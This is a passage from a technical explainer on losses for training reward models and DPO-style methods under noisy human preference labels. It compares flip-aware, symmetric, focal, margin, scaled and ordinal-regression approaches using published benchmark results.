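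Another approach updates the targets during training. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proposed one such method, iterative data smoothing, in 2024. Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce overfitting by replacing hard labels with soft ones, but say it doesn't address overfitting to wrong labels. Suppose, for example, that each pass moves a target one tenth of the way towards the model's current prediction. If the model gives a label a probability of 12%, the target would fall from 1 to 0.91 after one pass. But if the model has already memorized a flipped label, its prediction is close to 1 and the target hardly moves.

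### A flip probability for each comparison

A single ε fails when annotators mislabel some kinds of comparison more than others. In the earlier length example, annotators flipped 5% of labels when the better response was longer and 30% when it was shorter. Correcting both groups with the average rate of 17.5% leaves a reward gap of 1.4 when the shorter response is better, but removes any limit on the gap when the longer one is better. The correction therefore enlarges the learned length bonus.

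*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison. Its method, FA-DPO, includes this probability in the prediction, as the 2017 paper did with a constant rate. When the estimate is 0.5, the label has no weight. Above 0.5, the weight is negative, so training pushes towards the opposite label.

A small logistic regression estimates the flip probability from the responses' lengths, their log-probabilities and their DPO rewards. It uses averages and absolute differences of these values, so swapping the two responses doesn't change the estimate. The researchers first train this flip model using a partly trained language model, a stage they call warmup, and then alternate between updating the two models.

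The FA-DPO paper tested the method only with DPO, not with separate reward models. The training labels came from simulated annotators whose mistakes depended on features of the responses, and the test labels had no added flips. The table gives percent accuracy on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Pythia 1B, no added flips | Pythia 1B, 20% | Pythia 1B, 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, 20% | Llama 3.1 8B, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
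| DPO with log loss | 68.2 | 58.6 | 51.9 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 67.2 | 59.0 | 53.9 | 75.2 | 65.7 |
| DPO with noise-corrected loss | 70.1 | 61.7 | 47.7 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 78.8 | 78.9 |

At 40% flips, the noise-corrected loss did worse than plain log loss on both models, as the length example suggests. FA-DPO's advantage is large, but the test favors it. The simulation flipped every comparison whose flip probability exceeded a threshold, so the errors followed a sharp, learnable rule. A logistic model generated those probabilities, and FA-DPO used a logistic model of response length to estimate them. Real annotators' mistakes are unlikely to be so regular. The methods also differed less when judged on generated text. At 40% flips, Pythia's win rate against its starting model was 69.8% with FA-DPO, 67.1% with smoothing and 64.4% with log loss.

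The method also has trouble distinguishing wrong labels from wrong scores. If the model predicts a preference with probability p and a flip with probability ε, the recorded label has probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε gives the same number. If the model can recognize a kind of comparison, the loss on those comparisons is therefore the same whether it treats the annotators as usually right or reverses its preferences and treats them as usually wrong. Which of these it learns has to depend on what the language model learned first. Xu and colleagues prove that their flip estimates converge quickly, but only if the model's preference probabilities are already correct.

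Accuracy depends heavily on this starting point. In the FA-DPO paper's experiments on a cleaned version of Anthropic's data with 20% flips, the method reached 97 to 99% accuracy with warmup and 77 to 85% without it. If the model first learns a bias, such as a preference for long answers, FA-DPO may classify labels that contradict that bias as flips. Re-annotating a few hundred comparisons would give the trainer independent flip rates to compare with FA-DPO's estimates.

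## Losses that weight misranked comparisons differently

Researchers have tried changing the loss function, rather than the labels or their targets, so that a badly misranked comparison produces a larger or smaller gradient than it does under log loss. Giving misranked pairs more weight helps if the labels are right and the pairs are hard, while giving them less weight helps if the labels are flipped.

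### The weights compared

In the table, p = σ(Δ) is the predicted probability of the recorded preference. The last five columns give the gradient weight at each reward gap.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient weight | Δ = 4 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 0 | Δ = −2 | Δ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−Δ) | exp(−Δ) | 0.018 | 0.135 | 1 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| Squared error on the gap, target 1 | (Δ − 1)² | 2(1 − Δ) | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
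| Focal, γ = 1 | −(1 − p)^γ log p | (1 − p)^γ (1 − p − γp log p) | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.423 | 0.999 | 1.035 |
| Log loss | −log p | 1 − p | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | max(0, 1 − Δ) | 1 if Δ < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tempered log, k = 0.5 | (1 − p^k)/k | p^k (1 − p) | 0.018 | 0.112 | 0.354 | 0.304 | 0.132 |
| Brier | (1 − p)² | 2p(1 − p)² | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0.185 | 0.035 |
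| Sigmoid | 1 − p | p(1 − p) | 0.018 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so weights are best compared within a row. A pair misranked by 4 weighs 55 times as much as a tie under exponential loss, 5 times as much under squared error, 2.4 times as much under focal loss, twice as much under log loss and the same under hinge loss. Under the last three losses in the table, the misranked pair weighs less than the tie, and under sigmoid loss it has 7% of the tie's weight.

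Exponential loss and squared error raise the weight on badly misranked pairs. Focal loss, which comes from image recognition, raises it only slightly. It mainly reduces the weight on pairs that the model ranks correctly, so misranked pairs make up a larger share of the total. Hinge loss gives a pair a weight of 1 until the gap reaches the margin, and 0 after that.

The other three losses reduce the weight on misranked comparisons. Brier loss is the squared error between the predicted probability and the label. The tempered log, also called generalized cross-entropy, approaches log loss as its parameter k approaches 0 and becomes sigmoid loss at k = 1.

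When labels are noisy, the choice of loss affects how much of the total weight falls on flipped labels and where a single pair's gap settles if 90% of its labels favor one response. The next table gives the weight on flipped labels for the earlier example of 100 comparisons with 10 flipped labels and gaps of 2 in favor of the better response.

| Loss | Flipped labels' share of the weight | Gap at which the pulls balance |
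|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 86% | 1.1 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Log loss | 45% | 2.2 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Tempered log, k = 0.5 | 23% | 4.4 |
| Brier | 45% | 2.2 |
| Sigmoid | 10% | no limit |

Brier loss matches log loss in both columns, although it gives very little weight to a pair misranked by 4. Its weight is log loss's weight multiplied by 2p(1 − p), which is the same at Δ and −Δ. This factor reduces the influence of extreme gaps in both directions but does nothing to favor correct labels over flipped ones at a given gap size. However, Brier loss keeps predictions calibrated if the network is flexible enough.

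Squared error is missing from the second table because it pulls back any gap beyond its target. If a trainer sets the target to 1, a correctly ranked pair with a gap of 2 has a weight of −2, so training narrows it. Squared error still has an unusual advantage. With a flip rate of ε, its average is

(1 − ε)(Δ − 1)² + ε(Δ + 1)² = Δ² − 2(1 − 2ε)Δ + 1.

For a linear model, this loss is lowest when every score gap is 1 − 2ε times its value under clean labels. Random label flips therefore shrink the scores without changing their order.

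IPO, a variant of DPO, uses this kind of loss. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it as a baseline in *ROPO*, where they trained 7-billion-parameter models with extra flipped labels. On a summarization task with 40% of labels flipped, IPO's win rate for Llama 2 was 51.6%, against 35.2% for ordinary DPO, but for Mistral it was 45.2%, against 49.6% for DPO. The advantage with flipped labels is not reliable in practice, at least for DPO-style training.

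### Why symmetric losses tolerate random flips

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) always equals the same constant K. Sigmoid loss qualifies, because σ(−Δ) + σ(Δ) = 1. If Δ is the gap in favor of the better response and annotators flip a share ε of labels at random, the average loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ) + εK.

The second term doesn't depend on the model. The first is the loss on correct labels multiplied by a number that is positive when ε is below one half. The scores that minimize the loss on correct labels therefore also minimize it on labels flipped at rate ε, and the trainer doesn't need to know ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues prove this for reward models in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), building on 2015 work by van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson on ordinary classification.

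A symmetric loss gives a comparison the same gradient weight at Δ and −Δ. A flipped label therefore has as much weight as a correct label on the same pair, and if 10% of the labels at a given gap size are flipped, they have 10% of the gradient weight at that size. Under log loss, a flipped label has exp(Δ) times the weight of a correct label on the same pair.

Log loss can't satisfy the symmetry condition ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) = K, and neither can any other useful convex loss. If ℓ is convex, its mirror image ℓ(−Δ) is convex too, so K − ℓ(−Δ) is concave. Symmetry makes K − ℓ(−Δ) equal to ℓ(Δ), so ℓ is both convex and concave, which means it is a straight line. A straight line that isn't flat has no lower bound. Nishimori and colleagues list one such loss, the unhinged loss 1 − Δ. It gives every pair a weight of 1 throughout training, so the gaps grow at a steady rate until something else stops them.

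The difference can affect which response ranks higher, even with unlimited data. Suppose a reward model scores responses by a weighted sum of accuracy and detail, and its training data contain three kinds of pairs:

- In a quarter of the pairs, the better response is ahead by 1 in accuracy and equal in detail.
- In another quarter, it is ahead by 0.01 in accuracy and 0.05 in detail.
- In the remaining half, it is ahead by 0.01 in accuracy but behind by 0.01 in detail.

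Scoring by accuracy alone would rank every pair correctly. But with 10% of labels flipped at random, log loss is lowest with coefficients of 2.3 on accuracy and 18.8 on detail. The third kind of pair then has a gap of −0.16, so the model misranks these pairs, which make up half the data, even though 90% of their labels are right.

This happens because the flips hold the gap for the first kind of pair to just over 2, which limits the coefficient on accuracy. The model can then fit the second kind only by putting a large coefficient on detail. Sigmoid loss isn't affected, because flips only multiply its average gradient by 0.8. Training with it from zero ranks all three kinds correctly. Tolerating flips isn't enough to make a loss accurate, though, since squared error with a target of 1 misranks the third kind even with no flips. The example is adapted from Long and Servedio's 2010 work on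 boosting.

### The cost of ignoring contrary labels

A symmetric loss also gives little weight to correct labels on pairs the model badly misranks. Suppose again that each step directly increases one gap by 0.1 times its gradient weight. Raising the gap from −4 to 0 takes about 50 steps with log loss and about 630 with sigmoid loss. Starting from −8, it takes about 90 steps with log loss and about 30,000 with sigmoid loss. If the model has learned that long summaries are always better, a correct label favoring a short one may have almost no effect with sigmoid loss.

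The problem is smaller at the start of training, when all the gaps are near zero and sigmoid loss gives every pair a weight of about 0.25. It becomes serious if the model picks up a bias early and the gaps widen before contrary labels correct it. It is also worse when a developer continues training an existing reward model on comparisons chosen to fix its mistakes, because the model starts out badly misranking them.

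Sigmoid loss also discards information about how divided people are. If a share q of annotators prefers response A to B, and d is A's score minus B's, the average pull on d is

(2q − 1) · σ(d)σ(−d).

This is positive for any majority in favor of A, so the gap grows without limit whether the majority is 51% or 99%, though more slowly at 51%. Log loss would settle at gaps of 0.04 and 4.6 respectively. In the earlier case where 60 of 100 annotators want a worked example and the other 40 want brevity, a model trained with sigmoid loss can rank all three responses in line with the majorities, as it would if trained on majority labels, but it then predicts near-unanimous agreement on a question that divides annotators 60 to 40.

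Label flips that depend on the response are another difficulty. Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided noise reduces to random flips in preference data, because swapping the two responses also reverses the label. Their motivating example is an annotator who systematically favors GPT-4's responses over GPT-3's. The argument works if the error rate depends on which response came first and the order is arbitrary, but not if the rate depends on something the model can recognize in the text, such as GPT-4's style, because each response keeps its style when the two are swapped.

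In the length example, where annotators flip 5% of labels when the longer response is better and 30% when the shorter one is, the average pulls under sigmoid loss are 0.9 and 0.4 times what clean labels would give. Both pulls are in the right direction, which is an improvement on log loss, where the same noise produces a length bonus of 1.05 points. But if the network can't fit both kinds of pair, sigmoid loss gives more than twice as much weight to pairs where the longer response is better. Nishimori and colleagues leave noise that varies with the content of the responses to future work.

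### Experiments with symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues trained separate reward models only for scoring images of handwritten digits, where a larger digit has a higher true reward. They drew 10,000 training labels from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped up to 40% of them at random, and trained a small network for 100 passes. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the network scored the larger digit higher, averaged over five runs. Ramp loss is a symmetric loss that gives a comparison a constant weight of 0.5 when its gap is between −1 and 1, and no weight otherwise.

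| Labels flipped | Log loss | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 10% | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 20% | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 30% | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 40% | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell 16 points under log loss and fewer than 6 under sigmoid loss. Accuracy still fell under the symmetric losses because the proof applies to unlimited data and the network had only 10,000 labels. The long training probably explains much of log loss's disadvantage, since 100 passes give a network time to memorize flipped labels. Most language reward models train for one or two passes.

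Flipping the first 10% of labels barely changed accuracy with the unhinged loss, but accuracy was much lower to begin with, so robustness to flips didn't make this loss a good choice when most labels were correct.

SymPO, a DPO-style training method, applies these losses to language models. In the tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained in one pass over 20,000 comparisons, and GPT-4o-mini judged its responses against reference responses. On UltraFeedback, raising the flip rate from 0 to 40% lowered the win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% with log loss and from 63.3% to 60.7% with sigmoid loss. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the win rate fell from 84.5% to 79.6% with log loss and from 85.8% to 82.1% with sigmoid loss. These differences are much smaller than those for the digits.

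The noise-corrected loss described earlier gave 55.2% on UltraFeedback at 40% flips, no better than plain log loss, even though it used the true flip rate. Its correction is right on average but adds variance, which is largest at high flip rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2026), the journal version, claims only "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods when noise is high.

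ROPO, which Liang and colleagues also tested only with DPO-style training, mixes the two losses instead of replacing one with the other. Its gradient weight is

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−Δ) · (1 + ασ(Δ)),

which corresponds to one part log loss and α parts sigmoid loss, scaled so that the largest weight is 1. With their usual setting of α = 14, the weight is about 1.00 at a tie, 0.59 at a gap of −2 and 0.31 at −4, and then levels off near 0.25. A correct label on a badly misranked pair therefore keeps some influence, however wrong the model is.

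Liang and colleagues keep the log loss component partly because it gives softer predictions, which they say may avoid discrimination against minorities. This protection is weak at α = 14, where a 60 to 40 split among annotators makes the opposing gradients balance at a predicted preference of 88% for the majority's choice. Smaller values of α worked better for dialogue and larger ones for summarization, which they describe as the more objective task.

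The complete method also removes the comparisons with the highest loss and adds new ones built from the model's own responses. To separate the effects of these steps, Liang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Method | No added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with log loss | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
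| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new comparisons | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

The loss alone did slightly worse than DPO without added flips, and at 20% and 40% flips it contributed more than filtering did. These results conflict with the paper's conclusions that the loss consistently improves performance and that filtering is the most effective part. Each win rate has a standard error of a little over one point, so only the 3.7-point gain at 40% flips is clearly larger than the sampling error.

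Liang and colleagues also report that, among the fifth of comparisons with the highest loss, 60% had flipped labels under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. Both losses fall as the gap rises, so for a given set of scores they would put the same comparisons in that fifth. The improvement must come from the scores, because the model trained with ROPO had fitted fewer of the wrong labels.

A result from robotics is less favorable to symmetric losses. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had small vision-language models judge which of two images showed a task closer to completion. They trained a preference model on these error-prone labels with log loss. They also tried the absolute error between the predicted probability and the label, which Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) had recommended for noisy labels, but it brought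 no improvement. For a yes-or-no label, this error is 1 − p, which is the same as sigmoid loss.

This setup may hide a difference between the losses. The robot received the true reward for finishing the task, plus a bonus based on the change in the preference model's score from one state to the next. Bonuses of this form don't change which behavior is best, so a mistaken score can only slow learning. In RLHF, mistakes in the score matter more because the score is nearly the whole reward. The labels also came from a model whose errors probably depend on what the images show, and the theory for random flips doesn't cover such errors.

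### Focal loss and its reverse

Focal loss and FocalPO start from the same idea, a factor that multiplies log loss, but apply it in opposite directions. Focal loss uses (1 − p)^γ, which shrinks the loss on correctly ranked pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, use p^γ, which shrinks it on misranked ones. They tested this only as a variant of DPO. The resulting gradient weight is

p^γ · (1 − p) · (1 + γ log p).

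They describe the curve as a bell with its highest weights near a gap of zero. At their setting of γ = 0.05, the formula reduces the weight of misranked pairs less than that description suggests. The weight is 0.47 at a tie, peaks at 0.71 near a gap of −2.2 and is still 0.64 at −4. A badly misranked pair therefore gets about two thirds of the weight that log loss would give it, which is still more than a tie gets.

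FocalPO differs even less from DPO in its Mistral runs, where β = 0.01. At that β, a difference of 50 between the two log-probability ratios produces a gap of only 0.5, and FocalPO's weights are within 10% of log loss's for gaps between −0.5 and 0.5.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, FocalPO raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 47.5% with DPO to 49.8%, and Mistral 7B's from 18.6% to 20.1%. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.5 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral. All four gains are within about 1.5 standard errors of zero, given test sets of 805 and 500 prompts. With AlpacaEval's correction for response length, Llama's gain was much larger, from 48.2% to 54.7%, and Mistral's was 1.9 points.

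Liu and colleagues also tried the usual focal factor, with γ = 1, and it did worse than DPO. They take this as evidence that training should concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly. But the experiment compares a strong change in one direction with a mild change in the other. Focal loss at γ = 1 cuts the weight on a pair with a gap of 2 by more than three quarters, whereas FocalPO at γ = 0.05 cuts the weight on a pair with a gap of −2 by a fifth.

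Their motivation also applies less to separate reward models. It comes from Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs. This happens largely because DPO uses a reference model, which a conventional reward model doesn't have.

Focal loss is still used to train conventional reward models. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) used it with γ between 0.5 and 0.9 on about 40,500 human-labeled comparisons. Its reward model combines information from all the tokens of a response instead of relying on the last one, which raised the RM-Bench accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 67.3% to 71.1%. The baselines used the same focal loss, so the gain comes from the new architecture and is not evidence for or against the loss.

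### Eight losses on a 27-billion-parameter model

The broadest test of different losses on a conventional reward model comes from the Skywork work described earlier, published in October 2024. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on their 80,000 curated comparisons, once with each of eight losses. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
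|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Log loss with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared error with margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
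| Pointwise cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Their conclusion that log loss "consistently outperforms alternative approaches" is too strong, given sampling error alone. RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, so an accuracy of 93.8% would have a standard error of 0.44 points if every comparison counted equally. But the average gives the four categories equal weight, so comparisons in the smaller categories count more, which raises the standard error to roughly half a point.

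All eight models ranked the same test pairs, which makes the differences in their accuracy somewhat more precise. If two models disagree on 120 of 3,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 0.37 points. With that error, log loss's leads of 0.1 to 0.5 points over the next four losses could easily be chance. Its lead of 0.9 points over the tempered log is borderline, and only its leads over squared error and pointwise cross-entropy are clearly larger than the error. The standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

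The second row hints at how large that variation is. If the gap is divided by a temperature T before log loss is applied, a network can undo the change by multiplying all its scores by T, so the same ranking minimizes the loss. Yet Chat accuracy fell by 1.5 points and Safety accuracy rose by 0.7. Temperature also affects the size of the early updates, so this isn't an exact repeat, but it suggests that differences of about a point in a category's accuracy mean little.

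Pointwise cross-entropy failed because it pushes every chosen response's score above zero and every rejected one's below zero, whatever the prompt, not because of how it weights misranked pairs. If the chosen response scores 5 and the rejected one scores 3, the order is already right, but this loss still pushes the 3 down with a weight of 0.95. It pushes a good response that lost to a slightly better one toward a negative score, and a poor response that beat a worse one toward a positive score. Log loss avoids this conflict because it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

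The tempered log is the only loss in the table that sharply reduces the weight on misranked pairs. Liu and colleagues write it with a parameter t = 1 − k and say only that t is negative, so k is greater than 1 and the loss reduces that weight more than sigmoid loss does. With t = −1, for example, the weight is p²(1 − p), which is 0.125 at a tie and 0.0003 at a gap of −4.

Such a loss can reinforce mistakes. If 70% of annotators prefer response A but the model currently gives A less than a 30% chance, the average update under t = −1 lowers A's score further. The tempered log model had the best Chat accuracy of the eight and nearly the worst on Chat-Hard, four points below log loss. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned the easy distinctions but stopped learning the hard ones, although the Chat-Hard category is small and each loss was run only once.

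The training data also favored losses that make no allowance for wrong labels. The curation described earlier probably left few flipped labels, so using a loss that tolerates them would have helped little. The table therefore can't show how the losses would compare on raw annotations with a flip rate of 20%.

The overlap between training prompts and RewardBench adds to the uncertainty. Removing the overlapping prompts and retraining with log loss raised the average by half a point. That shift is as large as log loss's lead over hinge loss and larger than its lead over either version of focal loss.

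## Using how strongly a response was preferred

Log loss gives a comparison the same gradient weight whether the annotator called the chosen response slightly or much better. Soft labels use this distinction by lowering the target for mild preferences. Two other methods leave the target at 1 and change the size of each pair's gradient with respect to the reward gap.

### A margin inside the sigmoid or a factor outside it

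In 2023, the developers of Meta's Llama 2 models introduced the first method, which subtracts a margin m from the reward gap Δ before applying log loss, giving −log σ(Δ − m). *Beyond Binary Preferences* lists the values they tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin improved the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easier to separate.

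In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) moved the preference strength m outside the logarithm. They call the result, −m · log σ(Δ), the scaled loss.

Both gradient weights follow from the log loss weight, σ(−Δ). Subtracting m from Δ shifts the curve, so the weight becomes σ(m − Δ). Multiplying the loss by m also multiplies the weight by m, giving m · σ(−Δ).

| Reward gap Δ | Strength m | Log loss | Margin | Scaled |
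|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (slightly better) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 (much better) | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 (slightly better) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 (much better) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |

With a margin of 3, a pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 gets a gradient weight of 0.88, and the weight falls to one half only when the gap reaches 3. A pair misranked by 1 gets only 1.1 times the weight of the pair ranked correctly by 1. Multiplying the loss by m instead keeps this ratio at 2.7, as in ordinary log loss, and has the same effect as putting m copies of the comparison in the batch.

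The two methods also treat conflicting labels differently. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators call response A much better and 25 call B much better. Log loss and the scaled loss both train the model to predict a 75% preference for A, but adding a margin of 3 raises this to 98%. If the 75 call A only slightly better and the 25 call B much better, the scaled loss leads to a prediction of 50%, because each of the 25 labels counts three times. Scaling therefore gives more influence to a minority with strong preferences, provided annotators use the strength levels in the same way.

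Wang and colleagues argue that a margin could make the model "optimize away from the correct predictions" because the loss is still 2.13 when the margin m is 3 and the reward gap Δ is 1. But the gradient on that pair always widens the gap in the labeled direction. Any harm has to come through other comparisons, because the extra weight the margin gives this pair may outweigh their gradients.

### Experiments with margin and scaled losses

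For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators judged each pair on a scale with three strengths in each direction and no option for a tie. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, as well as pairs that averaged to zero. This left 6,766 training comparisons. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on these in a single pass of about 53 updates.

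They also repeated the training starting from a regression model that had learned to predict each response's helpfulness rating on a scale of 0 to 4. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Loss | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Average, started from regression model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
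| Scaled | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model scored 93.0 on its own, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The evidence for scaling is moderate. In training from scratch, the scaled loss led by 1.2 points, about twice the sampling error of a single average. The researchers also used the test set, RewardBench, to choose which of up to four checkpoints to report for each run.

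They used the same data for DPO and describe the scaled version as the best of the three. But the Arena-Hard scores were 52.8 for log loss, 52.6 for the margin and 52.9 for scaling, with 95% confidence intervals of nearly 3 points either way.

Xie and colleagues found no reliable benefit from either method in their Unified-Feedback experiments. With log loss, the Gemma model averaged 72.25 on RewardBench and the Llama model averaged 75.24. The margin lowered these averages to 71.23 and 74.15. Scaling raised Gemma's average to 72.53 and lowered Llama's to 74.84, but if the printed log loss average for Llama is wrong, scaling did slightly better there too. The researchers didn't include either method in their check with five random seeds.

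The category scores conflict too. Scaling raised Chat-Hard and lowered Reasoning in HelpSteer2-Preference, but did the opposite for both of Xie and colleagues' models.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the strengths were measured. Xie and colleagues used the difference between the two responses' ratings as m, and suggest that noise in these differences hurt the models. When Wang and colleagues replaced their annotators' direct judgments of strength with rating differences, the score of the scaled model that started from regression fell from 93.7 to 92.9. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the starting model had already learned from those ratings. But ratings do miss some preferences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

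### Scaling and annotation errors

Wang and colleagues also claim that scaling is likely to make training more robust to annotation errors. They reason that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, and the scaled loss gives these less weight than strong ones.

This holds at the start of training but can fail later. Suppose a batch has 50 slight preferences, 10 of them flipped, and 50 strong ones, 2 of them flipped. At the start, when every gap is zero, flipped labels have 12% of the total weight under log loss and 8% under scaling. Once the model has learned to score the better response ahead by 1 in the slight pairs and by 3 in the strong ones, flipped labels have 41% of the weight under log loss and 43% under scaling.

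The advantage disappears because scaling multiplies the weights of correct and flipped labels of the same strength by the same factor. It can only move weight from slight preferences to strong ones, and the model has already fitted most of the correct strong labels. A flipped "much better" label on a pair with a true gap of 3 has a weight of 2.86, which is more than the combined weight of ten correct "slightly better" labels at a gap of 1.

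The HelpSteer2-Preference experiments don't settle whether scaling the loss by preference strength limits the harm from unreliable labels, because the researchers had removed the most disputed comparisons. When they put back the 10% of pairs with widely differing judgments, the scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using every annotator's judgment instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. Cleaning the data therefore still helped the scaled model, but without the same runs for ordinary log loss, we can't tell whether scaling made the drop smaller. A trainer can test whether stronger preferences are more reliable by re-annotating a sample at each strength level and comparing how often the preferred response changes.

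### Ties and graded preferences in one model

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended it with a threshold t that a score difference has to overcome before people tend to notice it. If d is A's score minus B's, then

P(A preferred) = σ(d − t), P(B preferred) = σ(−d − t),

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. With t = 1 and d = 2, annotators prefer A 73% of the time, prefer B 5% of the time and call a tie 22% of the time.

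For a label that favors A, the log loss in this model is −log σ(d − t), which is the margin loss with m = t. But the tie model is also trained on ties, which pull the gap back towards zero, each with a weight of 0.68 at d = 2. If a trainer discards the ties, ordinary log loss on the remaining labels fits a gap of 2.7 instead of 2, and the margin loss fits 3.7. This may be one reason the margin loss did poorly in HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators couldn't record ties and the researchers dropped pairs whose preference scores averaged to zero.

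*Beyond Binary Preferences*, published in March 2026, extends the same idea to graded preferences using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method. The method adds a threshold between each pair of neighboring levels and learns the thresholds together with the scores. Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At a score gap of 1, the model predicts "slightly better" with probability 24%, "better" with 26% and "much better" with 12%. A tie has probability 20%, and the remaining 18% goes to ratings that favor the other response.

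A label whose level lies between thresholds a and b pulls on the gap with a weight of

σ(a − Δ) + σ(b − Δ) − 1.

This is zero halfway between the thresholds, so "slightly better" moves the gap towards 1 and "better" moves it towards 2.25. At a gap of 3, a "slightly better" label narrows the gap with a weight of 0.74, whereas the margin and scaled losses would widen it. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so it keeps widening the gap, as a margin of 3 would. If the model orders all the training data correctly, scores and thresholds can grow together without limit, so the researchers add a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this.

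They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets with graded preferences. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in percent for the version whose thresholds are symmetric around zero.

| Base model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
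| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Ordinal regression has the highest mean over the six rows (78.5, compared with 76.8 for scaling), but it comes first in only three. Scaling beats the margin in five of these rows, but on RM-Bench the margin beats scaling in four of six. All the runs used one random seed, and the large swings between rows suggest that chance affects the rankings.

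These benchmark comparisons leave out plain log loss. In a separate analysis, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 made 433 RewardBench errors with log loss and 282 with ordinal regression. The 282 is hard to reconcile with the table, because the category scores behind the 84.3 imply a minimum of nearly 400 errors.

In the same analysis, when the reward model ranked a pair wrongly, the two scores differed by an average of 3.8 with log loss but only 0.5 with ordinal regression. The researchers interpret the smaller gap as better calibration. But the penalty on thresholds also limits the scale of the scores, while nothing limits it under log loss. A fair comparison would convert the gaps into predicted probabilities.

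The learned thresholds help predict how strongly annotators preferred a response. On 448 held-out comparisons, the ordinal model came within one level of the annotators' answer 72.5% of the time. When the researchers fitted thresholds to reward models that were already trained, the best result was 48.7%, from the model trained with the margin loss.

### Noise in the strength labels

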